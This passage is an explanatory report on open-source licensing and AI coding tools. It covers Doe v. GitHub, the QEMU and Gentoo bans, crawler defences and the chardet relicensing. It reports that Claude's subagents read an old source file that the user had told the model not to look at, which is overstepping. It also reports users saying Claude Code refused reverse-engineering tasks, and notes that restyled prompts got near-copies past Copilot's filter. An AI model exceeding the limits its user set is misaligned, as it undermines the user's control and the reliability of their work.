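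The panel decided the case without adopting an identicality requirement. It asked whether anyone had removed information from an existing copy, and under that test similarity is only evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that backed the companies, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that similarity between two works can help show removal. So a plaintiff doesn't lose merely because a copy is inexact. But verbatim output from a model isn't enough on its own, since the programmers alleged "essentially verbatim" copies and still lost.

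In practice this favours AI companies more than the identicality rule would have. In a law review note, Bersh (2026) proposed that rule specifically for language models, with companies liable only for output that exactly matches training data, where the removal is clear and a developer could technically have avoided it. Under Bersh's proposal, Doe 5's verbatim test might have been enough for a claim.

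### What remains of the case

Two contract claims are left. Miller did not name them, but they are almost certainly the two that Tigar's January 2024 order lists and that the companies did not challenge at that stage. In the first, the programmers argue that anyone who uses open-source code accepts its license as a contract, and that the companies broke it by supplying code without attribution. In the second, they argue that GitHub sold licensed materials by charging for Copilot, breaking its own terms of service, under which users do not give it the right to sell their content.

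Both claims were still before the district court in September, as O'Brien stressed, and the court does not appear to have ruled on them by early December. The license claim is much closer than the DMCA claim to what many open-source developers object to. It may also be worth less money, because contract damages usually depend on loss, and it is hard to put a price on a missing credit line for code that anyone may use for free.

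### Why friends of open source disagreed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and long-standing ally of free-software developers, supported the companies on appeal. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the ruling a big win for "internet users and programmers". The plaintiffs were also programmers, and their allies included the Authors Guild and the publishers' association STM, which argued that an identicality rule conflicted with the statute and with international copyright treaties.

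The EFF's concern extends beyond AI. Open-source developers constantly write programs that resemble existing ones, sometimes to make them compatible. If a similar work without the original's notice were enough for a DMCA claim, a volunteer who wrote a date library much like someone else's could face thousands of dollars in damages for each copy, even without proof of infringement. CCIA made much the same point about individual users who adapt and share digital content. The EFF also argued that Congress had not created a new right of attribution in the DMCA. In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025), the programmers denied asking for one and said that the companies had conceded the only issue on appeal.

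An author who chose the MIT license gave up payment and control but kept the right to credit, which can bring users, contributors and job offers. If a model can supply the substance of the code without the credit, the author gets very little in return. The author of a GPL program would also lose the guarantee that improved versions will stay open.

Karen Sandler, a lawyer and the SFC's executive director, was more cautious than either camp. She told Vaughan-Nichols that the decision is "very easy to overread" and noted that the judges recognised generating code may still infringe copyright. That possibility also matters to users who submit generated code to other projects.

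### Opt-outs and tools for finding the source

Some AI developers have let programmers opt out of having their code used for training. The best-known case is BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which in 2022 published The Stack, a large dataset of source code. The dataset at first included only code under permissive licenses. Developers could check whether it contained their repositories and ask for their removal. People who downloaded The Stack had to agree to keep their copy up to date, so that removals would apply to it too.

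BigCode honoured the opt-out requests by removing those people's code from the data it used to train its 2023 model, StarCoder. But code was included by default, so the scheme protected only people who heard of it in time. Copies of their code from other people's repositories could remain in the dataset, and removing code did not affect models already trained on it. The scheme also covered only one dataset. Copilot offered no such choice, and the programmers in the lawsuit quoted a description of its training data as "all available public GitHub repositories".

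Leaving out copyleft code did not solve the attribution problem, since permissive licenses also require attribution. BigCode therefore built a search tool that let StarCoder's users check whether generated code matched the training data and find the original license. In 2022 GitHub introduced a filter that blocks Copilot suggestions matching public code, and it later added a feature that shows users the source and license of a match.

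These tools address the third step of the programmers' argument and are probably the most practical response so far. They catch close matches but miss looser ones. Researchers led by Daphne Ippolito showed in 2022 that small changes to the style of a prompt could get near-copies past Copilot's filter. A user must also leave the tool on and act on what it finds. GitHub built these features while critics were pressing it on this point, so the criticism probably had some influence, but the timing alone does not prove it.

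### Extending copyleft to models

Other critics want new licenses. *Хватит халявы* (roughly "No more freebies"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes one proposal by legal researchers, the Contextual Copyleft AI License (CCAI), which aims to extend the logic of the GPL to AI. Anyone who trained a generative model on code under this license would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data.

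The proposal depends on two legal conditions. First, as the researchers acknowledge, courts would have to decline to treat training as fair use. Like the GPL, the license can bind only a company that needs the author's permission, and fair use requires none. Second, courts would have to treat a model as a derivative work of its training code, just as an extended version of the date library is a derivative work of the original. That is harder to argue for a model that learned from millions of projects and reproduces few of them.

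The license would also be difficult to enforce, because an author would have to show that a company had trained on the code, and most companies do not publish their training data. A cautious company could leave CCAI code out of its training data, in which case the license would work as an opt-out and would not lead the company to open its models. Nor would the license cover the large amount of code that developers have already published under MIT or the GPL. For now it is a proposal in a law journal, and there is no record of it changing how any company trains its models.

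### Crawlers and the cost of being read

Training also costs some projects money directly. AI companies and their suppliers collect text and code with crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, and many projects pay for their own servers with donations. A crawler could copy a project's code efficiently by cloning the repository, which transfers the whole history once in compressed form, but many crawlers instead follow every link on the project's website. A repository with 1,000 files and 10,000 commits can have up to ten million pages, one for each file at each point in its history, and the server may have to generate each page on request.

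Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month, costing more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. Many crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should not access, so administrators turned to blocking them. The clearest evidence that any of these responses worked comes from Read the Docs, which said that blocking AI crawlers cut traffic for its downloadable files by about 75%, from roughly 800 to 200 gigabytes a day.

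Blocking crawlers became harder as they spread their requests over many addresses and posed as ordinary browsers. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. The browser must guess numbers until one, combined with a text from the server, produces a hash (a scrambled value of fixed length) that begins with a set number of zeros. Each additional zero makes the search sixteen times longer, so four zeros take about 65,000 guesses on average, which most computers manage within seconds. The browser then keeps a pass for later pages.

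In March 2025 the administrators of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, reported that only about 3% of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours had passed the Anubis test. Some of the failures may have come from people who had switched off JavaScript, which Anubis needs, but most were surely automated. Anyone with a data centre can easily solve the puzzle it sets. Anubis probably worked mainly because many crawlers could not run JavaScript, and their operators could fix that. In August 2025 the administrators of Codeberg reported that some crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

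## Whether a contributor can certify code that a model wrote

The appeals court in *Doe v. GitHub* did not decide whether generated code can infringe the copyright in a model's training code. A contributor who submits generated code to a project that uses the DCO cannot leave the matter open, because her sign-off states that she has the right to submit what she sends. Several projects concluded that nobody can honestly make that statement about a model's output, and banned it. Their argument runs as follows:

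1. A contributor must certify that she has the right to submit her code under the project's license.
2. Generated code may copy or derive from code whose license does not allow this.
3. The contributor cannot tell whether it does.
4. Therefore she cannot certify generated code.

Yang and colleagues found that provenance and licensing was one of seven recurring concerns in the projects they studied.

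### The bans at Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU

*AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024) reports that Gentoo's governing council unanimously approved its ban on 14 April 2024. Contributors may not submit anything they created with the assistance of language-processing AI tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) lists copyright first among its reasons, before quality and ethics. The council feared that generated code might violate other people's copyright, and that it might weaken Gentoo's own copyright and so void the guarantees of copyleft. It offered to revisit the ban for any tool that raised no copyright, quality or ethical concerns.

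The ban covers only Gentoo's own work, so the distribution still packages outside programs whose developers use AI. wRAR (2026) pointed out this exemption in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* when a participant in Debian's discussion cited Gentoo as a precedent for keeping generated code out of Debian's archives.

Under an older NetBSD rule, anyone who adds code written by someone else must check its license, confirm that the person offering it is the sole author, and ask whether that author copied any of it. A language model cannot answer the last question reliably. In May 2024, NetBSD's developers extended the rule to say that generated code is "presumed to be tainted code" and that nobody may commit it without written approval from the core team that leads the project (*misc/58260*, 2024). A contributor could in principle overcome the presumption by persuading the core team that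 a piece of code is clean.

The developers of QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's hardware so that other operating systems can run on it, made this argument most fully in 2025. QEMU's *Code provenance* states that contributors must "fully understand" the copyright and license status of their patches to satisfy the DCO. In the developers' view, this status has no settled legal basis for model output. Training data often include large amounts of restrictively licensed material, and even a model trained only on open-source code would have learned from code under many licenses, some incompatible with QEMU's. The developers therefore could not see how anyone submitting model output could comply with clause (b), for work based on licensed code, or clause (c), for code passed on by someone else.

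AI vendors told users they could license a model's output as they liked, but QEMU's developers noted in the commit that introduced the ban that vendors have a conflict of interest in saying so. The developers would decline any patch they knew or suspected contained model output. Contributors could still use AI to research or debug, provided none of its output went into the patch.

The reasoning spread to at least one related project. In July 2025, Hrdina (2025) proposed that libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines, adopt QEMU's text, changing only the project's name and the link to the DCO.

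RedMonk's 2026 list of AI policies still includes the bans at Gentoo and NetBSD. QEMU's developers replaced their ban with a limited permission in December 2026, after debating most of the premises behind it.

### What a sign-off promises

The DCO requires less than QEMU takes it to require. A contributor certifies that she has the right to submit the code, not that she fully understands its copyright status. Under clause (b) she certifies only to the best of her knowledge, which she can honestly do if she has checked the code with reasonable care.

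Clause (a) of the Developer Certificate of Origin fits a contributor who used a model more naturally, since it covers work she created "in whole or in part". But the clause isn't limited to what she knows, so if the model copied a protected function, her statement that she has the right to submit it is false, however careful she was. Someone who writes every line herself takes the same risk, because she may unknowingly reproduce code she once read, and projects have never asked her to prove that she hasn't.

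Clause (a) fits badly when the contributor only prompted a model and forwarded its output, because it is doubtful that she created any of the code. Clause (c) does not help, because the model is not a person and cannot certify anything. The certificate therefore suits a patch that a contributor shaped with a model's help better than one she only passed on.

### How often models copy

The second premise combines two claims. One is that all output derives from the training code, so every answer inherits the licenses of everything the model was trained on. QEMU's concern about incompatible training licenses seems to rely on a similar claim. American courts have so far given it little support. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, a federal judge wrote in 2023 that the plaintiffs would have to show that a model's output incorporated part of their books. Under that approach, the date library's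 author has a claim only on model-written date functions that reproduce protected parts of the library.

The other claim, that models sometimes reproduce particular passages, is true. Several groups have measured how often this happens, and their results differ widely because they asked different questions.

| Measurement | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, current documentation | Compared ordinary Copilot suggestions with public code on GitHub | Matches in fewer than 1% of suggestions |
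| LiCoEval (Weiwei Xu and colleagues, 2024) | Asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source code | 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to the original |
| Delft University of Technology (2024) | Gave a model the openings of training passages they had already identified as extractable | The model completed 47% of them |

The Delft researchers were trying to make the model reveal its training data, so the 47% is evidence of what a model can store but little evidence of what a normal user receives. LiCoEval is more relevant to the certification argument. It set a similarity threshold high enough to make independent creation unlikely, and it also asked the models which license applied. Most models did badly, particularly on copyleft code, so asking a model where its code came from is a poor way to check.

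The rate of 1 or 2% probably overstates copying in everyday contributions, because a patch to an existing project depends on that project's own names and structure, and there may be nothing similar to copy. But the rate is per function, so a contributor who accepts thousands of functions would probably receive some near-copies, as would a large project that merges many such contributions. These studies also used older models than contributors use now. Larger models have tended to memorise more, but developers have since put more effort into removing duplicates from training data and filtering output.

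### What people know about their own code

The third premise is that a contributor cannot tell where generated code came from. Defenders of AI-assisted work reply that human contributors often can't tell where their own code came from either. Programmers learn by reading code and can reproduce something they read years ago without noticing. American copyright law does not excuse unconscious copying. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied another song in "My Sweet Lord".

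Programmers also copy knowingly. Sebastian Baltes and Stephan Diehl studied code copied from Stack Overflow, whose license requires credit, and estimated in 2018 that programmers had properly attributed at most a quarter of the snippets. Almost half of the developers they surveyed admitted to copying without attribution. For years, open-source projects relied on a sign-off when accepting contributions from people like these.

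Even so, contributors who write their own code know more about its origins than model users do. They know whether they pasted a function from a website or had another project open while they worked, and can usually tell a maintainer who asks. Model users know what they requested and can see the output, but they cannot observe any copying. This difference justifies asking more of model users, but not treating their code as impossible to certify, because they can look for copies afterward.

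### What duplicate-detection tools catch

A typical code scanner breaks a file into short overlapping runs of characters or words, turns each run into a number called a fingerprint, and looks up the fingerprints in an index of public code. If someone copied forty lines from the date library, dozens of fingerprints will match and the scanner will identify the library. GitHub's filter works similarly, comparing a suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public repositories on GitHub.

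Scanners are good at finding long literal copies, which are also the copies most likely to lead to a legal claim. They are worse at finding copies with renamed variables or reordered statements, although some handle renaming by replacing all names with a placeholder before comparing. They can't find code missing from their index, such as a company's private files or projects on sites they don't cover. A matching function may appear in hundreds of repositories under several licenses. The contributor then has to work out which copy came first, or whether the passage is too short and conventional for copyright to protect.

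A scan therefore leaves some risk, but after a clean result, the claim that the contributor "cannot tell" is true only in the sense that she cannot be certain. Whether a clean result is enough depends on how much certainty a sign-off requires, and several large organisations have answered that question.

### The reply of the foundations and Red Hat

The Linux Foundation allows generated code in its projects. Contributors must check that the AI tool's terms do not conflict with the project's license. If the output includes someone else's copyrighted material, they must have permission to use it and pass on the notice and license details. The Apache Software Foundation has a similar rule, but contributors need only reasonable certainty that its conditions are met, which they can get from a tool that reports matches or from a scan. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack,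 generally permits AI-assisted contributions if contributors and reviewers follow its checklists.

These organisations apply the existing rule to code written by a model. A contributor was always responsible for third-party material in her patch, and she remains responsible when a model put it there. The Linux kernel's developers rely on the same sign-off, and in October 2026 they dropped their requirement to tag AI assistance (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*).

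Lawyers at Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, also argued in 2025 that the DCO has never required every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. Patches have always contained material that copyright does not protect, such as routine declarations, and contributors have signed them without difficulty. On this view, a person who reviews the output and discloses her use of AI can sign. Red Hat still conceded that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored".

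Foundations and companies can be more relaxed than volunteers. Red Hat has lawyers, and Microsoft promises to defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims if they keep the filters on. That promise does not cover a project that merges a customer's code.

### How QEMU changed its rule

QEMU's developers began by looking for exceptions to the ban. A 2025 proposal, QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, would have admitted changes with limited creative content, such as mechanical transformations. If a developer asks a model to rename a field throughout the code, the result follows from her instruction and leaves little room for copying. The developers never added that exception to the policy, but they invited contributors to argue for others by persuading the project that they could credibly claim compliance in their own case. Bonzini wrote in *docs/code-provenance* that such exceptions did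 not solve the copyright problem, but recorded that the project was comfortable with a position a reasonable contributor could hold.

In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* that the ban be replaced. He agreed with its central concern, that careful reading is not a practical way to detect copied code. But he argued that the balance of risk had shifted, because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble and organisations such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. The lack of serious legal trouble is fairly weak evidence, because copyright owners rarely sue volunteer projects and copied code can go unnoticed for years. Bonzini himself warned that even an unfounded dispute would be a long distraction for a community without a company's legal backing.

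His proposal aimed to limit the damage a copied passage could do. It would have allowed AI output in tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, all of which the project could easily remove if a problem emerged. Contributors could not have used AI output in core code, on which other parts of the program depend, unless a maintainer agreed in advance.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to that last exception. He argued that if the purpose was to limit how much code the project might have to remove, the limit should apply to everyone, and no single maintainer should be able to waive it. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. Bonzini gave the example of routine code that a model generates from a specification the contributor has already written. These replies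 answer Maydell's objection for code with an obvious local origin, but not for more general code, such as a sorting routine, that many other projects also contain.

In December, QEMU's developers began accepting small portions of generated code if contributors mark them with an "AI-used-for:" line and take responsibility for them, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). They postponed a decision on large changes because the community had not reached consensus. The developers noted that AI tools had become much more capable and that a model reviewing a change can now offer a ready fix or a test that confirms the bug. The usefulness of the output contributed at least as much to the policy change as any new legal certainty did.

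### Whether anyone owns generated code

Gentoo's council had also worried that generated code might have no copyright at all, which is a separate question from whether it copies someone else's work. If a model reproduces a protected function from the date library, the library's author still owns that function. But a model may also produce something new that belongs to nobody. The contributor then needs no one's permission to submit the code, so the lack of copyright doesn't prevent them from signing the DCO, but it makes the project's license harder to enforce later.

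The Free Software Foundation Europe's analysis *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that software without copyright is in the public domain, and that nobody has the right to attach terms to it, including copyleft terms. A company could take such code from a GPL program, improve it and keep the improvements secret. An author who chose the MIT license would lose less, mainly the right to credit.

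The rules on ownership differ by country:

- **United States.** Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office took this view of computer-assisted works as early as 1965 and reaffirmed it in January 2025. It holds that prompts alone do not make the user the author of the output, but that a person can own what she writes herself, along with creative changes to the output or a creative arrangement of it. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in March 2025.
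- **European Union.** No single EU law addresses model output. In a 2024 questionnaire by the Council of the EU, most member states considered existing copyright principles sufficient, and FSFE reports that they regarded wholly generated work as unprotected. Partly generated work may be protected if the human contribution to the creative process was significant.
- **United Kingdom.** A 1988 statute protects computer-generated works that have no human author for 50 years, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. That might be the user or the company that runs the model. It's also unclear whether such a work can meet the modern test of originality, which looks for an author's own intellectual creation. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection.

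For an established copyleft project, a few passages without copyright protection make little difference, because anyone who copies the whole program also copies its human-written parts and needs the license for those. The risk grows with the share of generated code. If contributors let models write entire modules, a competitor could copy those modules without following the license, and in a lawsuit the project would have to show which lines people wrote. The dispute over chardet, a Python library whose maintainer used a model to replace its LGPL code, also raises the question of who owns the new version.

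### A 200-line patch

Suppose the date library is under the GPL, and a contributor wants to add week numbers to it. A model writes 200 lines in ten functions. She keeps five functions, totaling 100 lines, unchanged and reworks the other 100 lines by hand.

She can rely on clause (a) of the DCO because she created part of the patch, but only if she has the right to submit all of it. Her edits do not remove the risk that the second half contains copied code. If the model copied a function and she changes some of its lines, the result is a modified copy and still requires permission. She would avoid needing permission only by replacing all of the copied expression.

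At LiCoEval's rates, each function has a 0.88% to 2.01% chance of being strikingly similar to existing code. If those chances are independent, at least one of the ten will be strikingly similar roughly 8.5% to 18% of the time. That range is plausible for calendar arithmetic, which many libraries contain, though it could differ for a newer model. The risk is high enough to make a scan worthwhile.

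If the scan shows that one function matches 25 lines of an LGPL library, she can rewrite the function from scratch. She can also keep it, since LGPL code can generally go into a GPL program, but she must then restore the copyright notice and rely on clause (b). If the scan finds nothing, her sign-off is honest, although it might still be wrong.

Whether a project accepts the patch depends on its rule:

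| Project or proposal | What happens to the patch |
|---|---|
| Gentoo | Contributors may not submit any of it |
| NetBSD | It needs written approval from the core team |
| QEMU, 2025 ban | The developers decline all of it |
| QEMU, Bonzini's May 2026 proposal | Too long for a small bug fix; she would have to approach a maintainer first |
| Linux Foundation guidance | She may sign and submit it after checking for third-party material |

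Once the patch is in the library, American law would probably give the contributor copyright in the lines she reworked, as long as her changes are creative enough, but not in the 100 lines she left alone. The result would probably be similar in EU countries. In Britain, someone might own the untouched lines too. An American company could copy the five untouched functions into a closed program without breaching the GPL, but if it copied the whole patch, it would have to follow the license for her lines.

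To do this safely, the company would need to know which functions she left unchanged. Anyone can see this in the project's history if she committed the model's output first and her edits afterwards, but not if she submitted everything as one commit. Separate commits also give her evidence of what she wrote.

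## Rewriting copyleft code with AI to change its license

Some developers have taken a copyleft program, had a model write new code that does the same job, and published the result under a license with fewer conditions. Critics call this license laundering. Its legality depends on whether the new program is a derivative work of the old one.

### Derivative works and clean rooms

A derivative work builds on an earlier work and contains some of its protected expression. The US Copyright Act lists translation as its first example. If the date library is under the LGPL, a line-by-line translation into another programming language must stay under the LGPL too. But copyright does not cover what the library does, so someone who writes a different library that reads the same dates has no obligation to the first author.

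A programmer who has read the original may struggle to show that her own version is independent. Companies dealt with this problem through the clean-room rewrite. One team studies the original program and describes its behaviour, and a second team that has never seen the original code writes a new program from the description. If a passage in the new program resembles the old one, the company can argue that its programmers could not have copied it. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes Compaq's 1982 clean-room rewrite of the BIOS, the start-up software of IBM's personal computer, as the most famous example.

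The method took several teams weeks or months. A company would pay for that to enter the market for IBM-compatible computers, but rarely to escape the LGPL on a small library, because complying was cheaper. In *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that copyleft depends heavily on this friction as well as on copyright. Coding agents can now do a version of the same work in hours.

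### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that guesses a file's character encoding, the table that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL. He withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. It has over 130 million downloads a month.

Blanchard had two reasons to replace the code. The LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the set of modules installed with the language, and in 2021 he wrote that he would change the license if he could. The existing design also slowed down as languages were added, because each one meant more detectors running on every byte. Version 6 identified 88% of his test files correctly, up from 65% for version 5.2, but its speed fell from 55 files a second to 11.

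In late February 2026 Blanchard started again with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By his account, he wrote a list of requirements that included the same name, the same public interface and no GPL or LGPL code. He then had Claude work in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old source. The rewrite took five days, and he would have expected it to take months by hand. Version 7.0.0 came out at the beginning of March under the MIT license. It had about 4,000 lines of Python, ran 41 times as fast and was more accurate on his tests.

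Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened a complaint on GitHub titled "No right to relicense this project". He argued that anyone who modifies LGPL code must keep it under the LGPL. Calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference, he said, because the maintainers knew the old code well and so had not worked in a clean room. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights. Blanchard conceded that he had not separated the people who knew the old code from those writing the new, but replied that a clean room is only a way to produce independent code and that he could measure that independence directly.

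### How similar the versions are

His main tool was JPlag, which universities use to catch plagiarism. It ignores formatting and variable names and compares the remaining sequence of programming elements, so a copy with renamed variables still matches.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
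| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

JPlag found three routine matches between versions 6 and 7: import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to have the same pattern as unrelated lines. A second tool, Copydetect, found slightly more. The old and new versions of the main detector file overlap by about 10%, partly because both count empty bytes in a similar way and contain a similar table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard attributes these overlaps to the task, which is plausible because there are few ways to count bytes and the table contains facts.

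The second row of the table shows that average similarity can mislead. Blanchard regards version 6 as a derivative work, yet its average similarity to version 5.2 is only 3.3%, because he had added a lot of new material around detection code that he left unchanged. For version 7, the highest similarity is also low, which is much better evidence of independence from the earlier code. Even so, Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports the objection that anyone can ask a model to write in a different style, and a similarity checker will then classify the result as entirely new.

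### What old code reached the model

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started "with no access to the old source tree". Willison soon pointed out that the published plan for the rewrite referred to a file from the old version. Blanchard then reviewed his session transcripts and published a log that corrected his earlier statement.

The log shows that Blanchard directed Claude to three old files, nearly all his own work, to reuse material such as his list of which languages use which encodings. More seriously, subagents, helper processes that Claude starts for parts of a task, fetched the old version's main detector file without being told to and read all 567 lines. Blanchard admits he had tried to prevent this kind of exposure. It happened two days after he committed the finished detection engine, while he was working on compatibility with the old interface, so the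 file cannot have shaped the engine.

He also stresses that git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line, attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him. This is weaker support than it sounds, because git blame also credits maintainers with other people's lines that they reformat or rework, and he says the file still followed patterns that came from Mozilla.

Claude's training data had also included chardet. Without access to the source, the model could describe the old design in detail, including how the library checked whether a sequence of bytes was valid in a given encoding. But it left out several detectors and invented names for values that have none in the code. Blanchard concluded that the model had learned the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably reproduce the source code.

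### How the dispute ended

Late in March, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the GPLv3 and LGPLv3, commented that he saw no basis for concluding that version 7 had to be under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one or offered another workable theory of a violation. Willison had called both sides' arguments credible but leaned towards Blanchard. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker writes that Fontana's analysis is probably right.

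Fontana's view was informal, and he added that he would not have chosen the MIT license himself. But by then critics, who had a strong incentive to find copied passages, had had more than three weeks to search about 4,000 lines of public code. Their failure to find any is fairly good evidence that the code contains no obvious copying, though it does not rule out a claim that its structure was copied.

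Pilgrim does not appear to have sued, and the project has not returned to the LGPL. Corbet had expected the new license to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would have been expensive and uncertain. Blanchard later replaced MIT with 0BSD, which does not even require a copyright notice, so it hardly matters whether anyone owns the generated code. It is unclear whether the change removed the obstacle to including the project in Python's standard library. Meeker notes that the Python Software Foundation's licensing guidance names only Apache 2.0 and the Academic Free License as acceptable for contributed code, although she doubts that a more permissive license would be a problem.

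Many people objected on grounds of fairness more than law. Pilgrim and others contributed on the understanding that their work would stay under the LGPL, and one maintainer ended that arrangement for everyone. In Blanchard's defense, he had worked on the library in his spare time for over a decade, and it would be odd if that alone barred him from ever writing another encoding detector. Meeker argues that copyright lasts far too long for software, so authors who left a project years ago, and eventually their heirs, can obstruct the people who maintain it.

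### Where a rewrite stops being derivative

Corbet tested the similarity argument by imagining that a model had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The two versions would have almost no text in common, but most people would agree that the Lisp version derived from the original. Chardet's history supports his point, since Pilgrim made the first version by translating Mozilla's C++ detector into Python by hand, and the LGPL carried over.

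American courts address this problem with a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court first breaks the program into levels, from its overall purpose through the arrangement of its parts to individual lines. It then removes everything copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and whatever the task dictates. In the date library, it would remove the leap-year rule. Finally, the court compares what is left with the other program. A Lisp translation of chardet would fail this test because it would keep the original's arrangement of parts.

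Blanchard's best argument is therefore the change in architecture. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score of how likely its encoding was. The new one passes a file through twelve stages in turn, each of which either returns an answer or narrows the list of candidates. Engineers at Google and Mozilla had independently developed similar techniques for their own detectors. This comparison comes from an interested party, but unlike the similarity scores, it answers the Lisp objection.

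A rewrite based only on the tests is easier to defend. The date library's tests specify that it must accept 29 February 2000 and reject 29 February 1900, but not how. When Ronacher had a model port one of his own libraries to another language this way, the result had a different design. The new program must use the original's function names for the tests to run, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of such declarations from Java was fair use. A developer who copies the tests into the new project still has to follow their license. Ronacher described the chardet rewrite as using only the interface and the tests, but Blanchard's log shows that it used more than that.

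Replacing the license notice on copied code does not change the code's license. Rockchip, a chip maker, published video software under the Apache license that included code from FFmpeg, a widely used LGPL project. According to Hackaday's *GitHub Disables Rockchip’s Linux MPP Repository After DMCA Request* (2026), much of the code was copied verbatim, and FFmpeg's developers alleged that Rockchip had removed the authors' names and notices. Their private complaints went unresolved for nearly two years. They then sent GitHub a takedown request, which copyright owners can use to have infringing material removed, and GitHub disabled the repository.

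Chardet is the reverse case, with new code under an old name. Corbet thought that a new module called "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism. One critic, Luka Kladaric, wrote that "the value isn't in the code, the value is in the name". Blanchard kept the name so that everyone would get the faster version with their next update. This weakened his public case, because he called the code independent but released it as the next version of chardet. The name has little bearing on copyright, however, because trademark law governs project names. Meeker suggests that after so many years Blanchard may effectively control the name.

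The model's training is the hardest point to settle. A copyright owner who cannot prove copying directly usually has to show that the other side had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. A clean room is valuable because it disproves access. Meeker suggests that AI can serve as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the new code, but a model that can describe chardet's design from memory isn't neutral in that sense. For popular open-source programs, a clean room that uses a model probably cannot disprove access, so the dispute would depend entirely on similarity. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, accepts that. He compared AI to a blender whose output nobody can trace to any one source, and advised against rejecting programs over legal risk if they have verified low similarity to other works. None of the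 court decisions that Blanchard relies on involved a model.

### The end of copyleft, or of software copyright

If Blanchard's method is lawful, others can use it on any GPL program whose code and tests are public. Corbet wrote that the future of copyleft would then look even dimmer. Ronacher welcomed the prospect. He prefers permissive licenses and had wanted chardet under one for years, and he had already begun replacing readline, a GPL library for editing command lines.

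Meeker also thinks that copyleft is dying slowly, and she doubts that many rewrites made only to escape it will be worthwhile. The developer of a rewrite has to maintain it alone while the original keeps gaining fixes and features, and users may not trust the replacement. AI weakens the maintenance argument because a model can help with that work too, but trust is harder to replace. Chardet's users moved to the new version largely because its established maintainer published it under the established name, advantages an outsider would not have had.

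Perens went further and concluded that AI lets anyone put any open-source code under any license. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) extends the claim to commercial software, arguing that its copyright protection is effectively moot. Corbet also thought all kinds of software licenses might be at risk, and remarked that this could, ironically, achieve copyleft's real goal of ending copyright.

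ArtCraft is the main evidence for the claim about commercial software. In October 2026, its founder, Brandon Thomas, announced open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat Pro. He wrote them with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September, and published them under the MIT and Apache licenses. He described them as very early versions, and critics found them incomplete. ArtCraft has since added programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design.

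ArtCraft's developers call their programs clean-room reimplementations, built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave. PhotoCraft, for example, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, cautions that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room claim would hold up. The strength of that claim depends largely on how the developers studied the originals. If they had a model decompile Adobe's programs, which means reconstructing something like source code from the distributed files, they would have worked from a version of Adobe's code. If they only observed what the programs do, they never saw any protected code, and ArtCraft could have a better defence than chardet, because Adobe does not publish its source code and a model is much less likely to have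 trained on it.

Free software could gain a lot from AI rewrites, but it is also more exposed to them than proprietary software. Someone rewriting a GPL program can use its code, tests and design discussions, whereas someone rewriting Photoshop has to work out its behaviour from outside. AI companies may also restrict reverse engineering. In the autumn, users reported that Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had begun to refuse such tasks, and one developer could continue his only by switching to an older model. Walled Culture expects these limits to push people towards open-weight models.

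Even after ArtCraft, Adobe can use copyright to stop anyone from copying its code, just as FFmpeg's developers stopped Rockchip. But copyright never protected a program's behaviour, and companies were safe from imitation largely because it was slow and expensive. That practical protection is disappearing quickly, and it may well have mattered more to them than legal protection.

### Asahi Linux moves to the GPL

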